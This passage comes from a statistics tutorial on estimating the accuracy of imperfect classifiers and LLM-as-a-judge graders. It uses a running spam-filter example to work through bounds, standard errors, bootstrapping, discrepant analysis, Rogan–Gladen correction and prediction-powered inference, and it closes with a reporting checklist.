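
KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers vary. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in completeness. The judge's KR-20 also came close to the gold value partly by chance. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the real errors clustered within certain questions and answers, which raised it again.

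An estimate of a judge's accuracy could look good when checked against one panel of human raters and useless when checked against another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so correcting for noise among the raters would not reveal the conflict.

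### Bounds for judges with unknown dependence

Without a defensible assumption about shared errors, the verdicts alone place no limit on the share of correct answers. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this for any number of models and runs in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. This holds even if correct answers are at least as likely as incorrect ones to receive more acceptances, because that condition still allows judges whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

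Outside evidence about each judge restores some information. If a judge accepts a share p of the answers, and its sensitivity is at least s_min and its specificity at least t_min, then

(p + t_min − 1) / t_min ≤ π ≤ p / s_min

Suppose judge A accepts 70% of the answers, with a sensitivity of at least 0.9 and a specificity of at least 0.8. The share of correct answers is then between 0.625 and 0.778. If judge B accepts 60%, with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.9, the share is between 0.556 and 0.75. The share must fall within both ranges, so it is between 0.625 and 0.75, however much the judges' errors overlap.

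If the developer records which judge gave which verdict, the joint pattern of verdicts can sometimes narrow the range further. In an application to toxic comments with three models, using separate accuracy limits for each model made the range about half as wide as using only the number of positive votes. The developer still needs a source for the minimum sensitivities and specificities, usually a sample with human labels.

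## Sampling error, checks and a small labelled sample

Before paying for human labels, the provider will want to know how uncertain the label-free estimates are and which mistakes the data could reveal. Most calculations so far have treated the observed shares as exact, but another 1,000 messages from the same source would give a slightly different table.

### Standard errors

The *standard error* of an estimate measures how much it varies by chance from one sample to the next. When a formula gives the estimate from an observed quantity, the *delta method* approximates the estimate's standard error by multiplying the standard error of that quantity by the slope of the formula.

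Take the method that assumes a known prevalence and the same J for both filters, so that J = √(c / [π(1 − π)]). With labels coded as 1 and 0, the variance of c over samples of n messages is approximately

Var(c) = (E[(A − p_A)²(B − p_B)²] − c²) / n

For the two filters, the variance of c is (0.0606 − 0.0102)/1,000, so its standard error is 0.0071. The slope of J with respect to c is 1/[2Jπ(1 − π)] = 3.44, which gives the estimated J of 0.69 a standard error of 0.024. Its 95% interval is 0.645 to 0.741.

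That interval contains neither filter's J, which is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. It allows for chance variation in the table but not for the false assumption that the two values are equal. With a million messages, the interval would narrow to between 0.691 and 0.694 and still exclude both values.

The slope has J and π(1 − π) in its denominator, so the error grows quickly when the filters are weak or one class is rare:

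| Filters | Prevalence | J | Standard error of J, 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.024 |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.083 |
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Two weak filters (s = 0.6, f = 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.094 |

At 1% spam, the provider would need about 160,000 messages to bring the standard error back to 0.024. For the weak filters, c is 0.0084 with a standard error of 0.0079, so about one sample in seven would give a negative c and no estimate of J. The delta method is unreliable in such cases because it treats the formula as a straight line. Finding an interval for J² and taking square roots is safer, and puts the weak filters' J between 0 and 0.34.

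When several unknowns are estimated together, the errors in the estimates can also be correlated. Hui and Walter calculated standard errors from the information matrix, which describes how sharply the likelihood falls as the unknowns move away from their best-fitting values. In the tuberculosis data, the estimates of the Mantoux test's miss rate and the Tine test's false positive rate had a correlation of −0.35. Anyone who reacted only to the Tine test was either a case that Mantoux missed or a false positive for Tine, so raising one estimate tends to lower the other.

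### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* replaces the algebra with repeated sampling. The provider draws 1,000 messages at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, keeps each message's two labels together, and recomputes the estimate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some repetitions give impossible values, the provider should report how many, because dropping them makes the interval too narrow.

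The resampling has to reproduce every source of chance variation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often pairs of points from different reviews were similar. Pairs from the same paper are not independent, so each of the 10,000 repetitions resampled the 82 papers rather than individual pairs. Each repetition also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, because these were estimated from small labelled samples (61 correct out of 70, and 91 out of 94). The provider might similarly resample whole spam campaigns, because a filter's results on copies of the same message are not independent.

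### Confidence sets for bounds

When an analysis gives a range instead of one estimate, both ends have sampling error. Without any assumptions, the mean error of the two filters lies between 0.13 and 0.87, and each end has a standard error of 0.007. Moving each end outwards by 1.645 standard errors gives 0.119 to 0.881, which contains the true mean error in at least 95% of samples. More mail would narrow this wider range towards 0.13 to 0.87, but no further.

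The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the true value can't be near both ends of a wide range. In a very narrow range, it can be near both, and the interval would then miss it about 10% of the time. Obradović therefore uses a method whose coverage holds uniformly across narrow and wide ranges. It tests 100,000 candidate pairs of sensitivity and specificity. For each pair, it finds the largest violation of the bounds in the data, measured in standard errors. The confidence set contains the pairs whose largest violation doesn't exceed a threshold computed from 500 bootstrap samples.

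### Checks that need no labels

The data can contradict some assumptions, but every check has blind spots:

| Warning sign | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| c is negative | A negative J, or strong negative dependence within a class | Positive dependence; a shared wrong target |
| An estimate is outside 0 to 1 | Large violations of the assumptions | Violations that leave every estimate possible |
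| Two methods disagree | A false assumption that only one of them makes | A false assumption that both make |
| Results differ between subgroups | Error rates that change from group to group | Dependence that is the same in every group |

Sampling error can produce any of these signs, so the provider should compare the discrepancy with its standard error. For the two filters, c is 14 standard errors above 0. The second sign, like the algebraic ones available with three classifiers, appears only if the software allows rates below 0 or above 1.

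Two methods can agree and both be wrong. For the earlier pair of filters with extra shared errors, the Hui–Walter method and the method that assumes equal errors in both classes gave identical estimates, which were too high for both filters. Only the method that uses B's known error rates gave an impossible value.

The split into private and public mail is an example of a subgroup check. If each filter errs equally often on spam and good mail, the agreement rate should not depend on the proportion of spam. The filters pass this check, agreeing on 370 of the 500 messages in each group. If B instead had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the expected counts would be 398 and 350, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. But the filters with the shared errors would also pass the check, because they would agree on 400 messages in both groups.

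Since models with different forms of dependence can fit equally well and still disagree, the FDA recommends reporting the results of several.

### Labelling the disagreements

Suppose someone reads the 260 messages on which the filters disagree and finds that A is right on 180 and B on 80. The filters agree on the other 740, so A's accuracy is higher by exactly (180 − 80)/1,000 = 0.10. This calculation requires no assumption about independence or prevalence.

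The level of accuracy is still unknown, because it depends on the shared errors:

accuracy of A = 0.92 − e_AB

accuracy of B = 0.82 − e_AB

With no information about the agreements, A's accuracy could be anything from 0.18 to 0.92.

A provider who only wants to choose the better filter can save money by labelling a random sample of the disagreements. With 100 labels, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.019. If the 100 labels were spread over all the messages, the standard error would be 0.047, since most labels would go to messages on which the filters agree, which cannot affect the comparison.

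The FDA warns that labelling the cases where two tests disagree shows which test is right more often, but not by how much. This is correct for sensitivity and specificity. For example, filter A caught 30 more spam messages than B, but calculating the difference in sensitivity requires the total number of spam messages. The warning is too strict for overall accuracy, where the difference can be calculated directly from the counts.

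For some other measures, labels on the disagreements aren't enough even to rank two classifiers. The *F1 score* is twice the number of correctly flagged items divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of positive items. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, only one of which is positive. One classifier flags all three and the other flags none, so the one that flags none is more accurate. Both also flag the same three of the remaining seven items. If all three of those shared flags are correct, the more accurate classifier also has the higher F1 score, 0.86 against 0.80. If none is correct, its F1 score is lower, 0 against 0.20. The paper derives exact limits on such comparisons, which show when a user also needs labels for some of the agreements.

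### Labelling a sample of the agreements

The provider can estimate the missing quantity e_AB by labelling a random sample of the 740 agreements. Suppose the sample contains 100 messages and both filters are right on all of them. If a share x of the agreements were wrong, the chance of finding none would be (1 − x)^100, which falls to 5% at x = 0.0295. The shared error rate is therefore below 0.74 × 0.0295, or about 2.2% of all messages, with 95% confidence. Combined with the labelled disagreements, this bound puts A's accuracy between 0.898 and 0.92.

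In the example, 20 of the 740 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 100 would usually contain a few errors. If it contained three, the estimated e_AB would be 0.022 and A's estimated accuracy would be 0.898, with a 95% interval of 0.857 to 0.915. This method uses 360 labels in total. If the provider instead labelled 360 messages chosen at random from the full set, the standard error of A's accuracy would be similar (0.013 rather than 0.011), but the difference between the filters' accuracies would have a standard error of 0.021, whereas this method gives it exactly.

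Hawkins and colleagues extend this to sensitivity and specificity by sampling from each of the four cells. In their hypothetical example, 3,000 specimens have results from a new test and an imperfect reference, and 200 specimens from each cell go to a perfect third test:

| Cell | Specimens | Truly positive in the sample of 200 | Estimated share of all specimens that are truly positive and in this cell |
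|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 190 | 0.57 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Only the reference positive | 200 | 30 | 0.01 |
| Both negative | 400 | 30 | 0.02 |

The new test's sensitivity is (0.57 + 0.08)/0.68, or 95.6%, compared with 90% when measured against the reference. The calculation does not assume conditional independence. Hawkins and colleagues report a standard error of 0.007 and say that matching it with randomly chosen specimens would take about 1,450 perfect tests instead of 800. Recalculating from their figures gives a standard error of about 0.006, so the reduction in tests may be larger.

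### Why researchers criticised discrepant analysis

Medical researchers used to label only the disagreements and treat the agreements as correct, a practice called *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. This assumes e_AB is 0, so it overstates the accuracy of both tests by exactly the rate of shared errors.

For the two spam filters, the resulting accuracies would be 0.92 and 0.82, much closer to the truth than the agreement rate of 0.74. Hawkins and colleagues make the general point that discrepant analysis can be more or less biased than the raw comparison, and that the user cannot tell which.

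The bias is greater when positives are rare. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias is usually upward and that a low share of positives particularly affects sensitivity and positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. If 1% of the mail were spam, the filters would jointly flag about 27 messages in 1,000, and about 20 of those would be good. Discrepant analysis would count all 27 as spam and estimate that 27% of the messages A flags are spam, when the true figure is 8%.

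The FDA advises against the practice and illustrates it with 220 subjects. A new test and an imperfect standard agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on seven of those. A perfect third test agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disagreements. Revising the table accordingly raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% and gives an apparent sensitivity of 98% (45/46), but the true sensitivity is 86% (44/51). Revision can only raise agreement, because it only moves subjects from the disagreement cells to the agreement cells. Replacing the third test with a coin flip would still raise agreement to about 98% on average. The agency also objects that the new test's results help determine which subjects get a third test, and therefore influence the standard used to judge it.

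Some studies still retest only the disagreements. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* did this for four respiratory viruses and took the majority of three tests as the new standard. Two tests that agree already form a majority, so a third test could not have corrected an error they shared. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* also retested its 86 disagreements, and the third test agreed with the new test in 55 of them. But it reported these results separately and did not reclassify any samples, which seems better.

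### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Gold labels can also improve an estimate of prevalence. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction rearranges the formula for a proxy's positive rate:

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

The provider estimates s and f from a *calibration set*, a sample with both gold labels and the proxy's labels, and takes p from the much larger unlabelled set. For filter A, (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.30. The variance of the estimate is approximately

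[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m_0 + π² s(1 − s)/m_1] / J²

where n is the number of unlabelled items, and m_0 and m_1 are the numbers of truly negative and truly positive items in the calibration set. Dividing by J² makes the correction very imprecise for weak proxies, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to language-model judges, where π is the accuracy of the system being graded. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, its raw acceptance rate is too high for systems with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above 75%. In simulations with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled answers, 95% intervals from the corrected estimate contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw rate almost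 never contained it.

They also give a case in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1, even though the judge is mediocre. That case is unusually favourable because the judge accepts 30% of the answers, which equals its false positive rate, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the interval can extend only upward. At a true accuracy of 50%, the variance formula requires about 640 labels, while 384 randomly chosen, human-labelled answers would give the same precision without any judge.

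More generally, Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the same labels on a plain random sample. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above 0.71 even when unlabelled items are unlimited. Of the two filters, only A meets this condition. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

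### More efficient estimators

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the calibration set differently. It takes the proxy's positive rate on the unlabelled items and subtracts the amount by which that rate exceeded the true share of positives in the calibration set. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the true share in the calibration set and adjusts it:

π = (true share in calibration set) + λ × (p in unlabelled set − p in calibration set)

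The user chooses the weight λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. A useless proxy gets a weight of 0, so the estimate is the share of positives among the labelled items.

Suppose the provider has 1,000 unlabelled messages and labels another 200 at random. The standard errors of the estimated prevalence would be:

| Method | Using filter A | Using filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.032 | 0.032 |
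| Rogan–Gladen | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| PPI | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| PPI++ | 0.023 | 0.028 |

With filter A, PPI++ gives about the same precision as doubling the number of labels. With filter B, using the Rogan–Gladen correction is much worse than ignoring the filter.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the proxy is perfect. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, no standard estimator can beat optimally weighted PPI++. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

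They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27–0.30 for PPI++, 0.35–0.44 for PPI and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, the last of which gives almost no information. But an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be only 0.23–0.26 wide. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and their verdicts apparently added nothing useful.

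Rogan–Gladen's one advantage, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it remains unbiased when the calibration set has a different prevalence from the unlabelled items, provided that the proxy's error rates are the same in both. If the provider calibrated filter A on equal numbers of spam and good messages, Rogan–Gladen would still estimate the prevalence at 0.30, while PPI would give 0.34 and PPI++ about 0.39. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the calibration set is a random sample of the same items, and Rogan–Gladen when it is older or deliberately balanced.

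A developer can also reuse one Rogan–Gladen calibration for several systems if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. That condition is worth checking first, because there is evidence that judges favour models similar to themselves.

### What the labels replace

For the two filters, assuming known prevalence and equal J gave a standard error of 0.024 without any labels, but the estimate was 0.11 too low for A and 0.09 too high for B. With 200 random labels, the standard error of A's J would be about 0.046, nearly twice as large, but the estimate would centre on the true value of 0.8. Using labels removes the need to assume conditional independence, known prevalence and equal J, but it still requires a random sample and a labeller who makes few mistakes.

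Rare classes still require many labels. At 1% spam, 200 random labels would include about two spam messages. The provider could instead label all 287 messages that at least one filter flagged, which would find nearly all of the ten spam messages, including the nine that A caught. But finding no spam in a sample of 100 of the other 713 messages would still be consistent with 21 missed spam messages, so A's sensitivity could be as low as 29%. Supporting a higher figure would require labels for many more unflagged messages or an assumption about how often both filters miss the same spam.

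### A reporting checklist

A report on two proxies should:

1. Define the gold label and explain how the items were chosen.
2. Give all four cell counts, and say how many items had no usable label. The FDA suggests calculating results twice, once with unclear results as positives and once as negatives.
3. Give the range of accuracies that needs no assumptions, then the range or estimate after each added assumption.
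4. Explain why conditional independence is plausible for these proxies, and show how the estimate changes with c_1 and c_0.
5. Give 95% intervals, and list every quantity treated as known.
6. Report impossible estimates before any truncation.
7. State how many disagreements and agreements received gold labels, how they were selected, and how many shared errors turned up.
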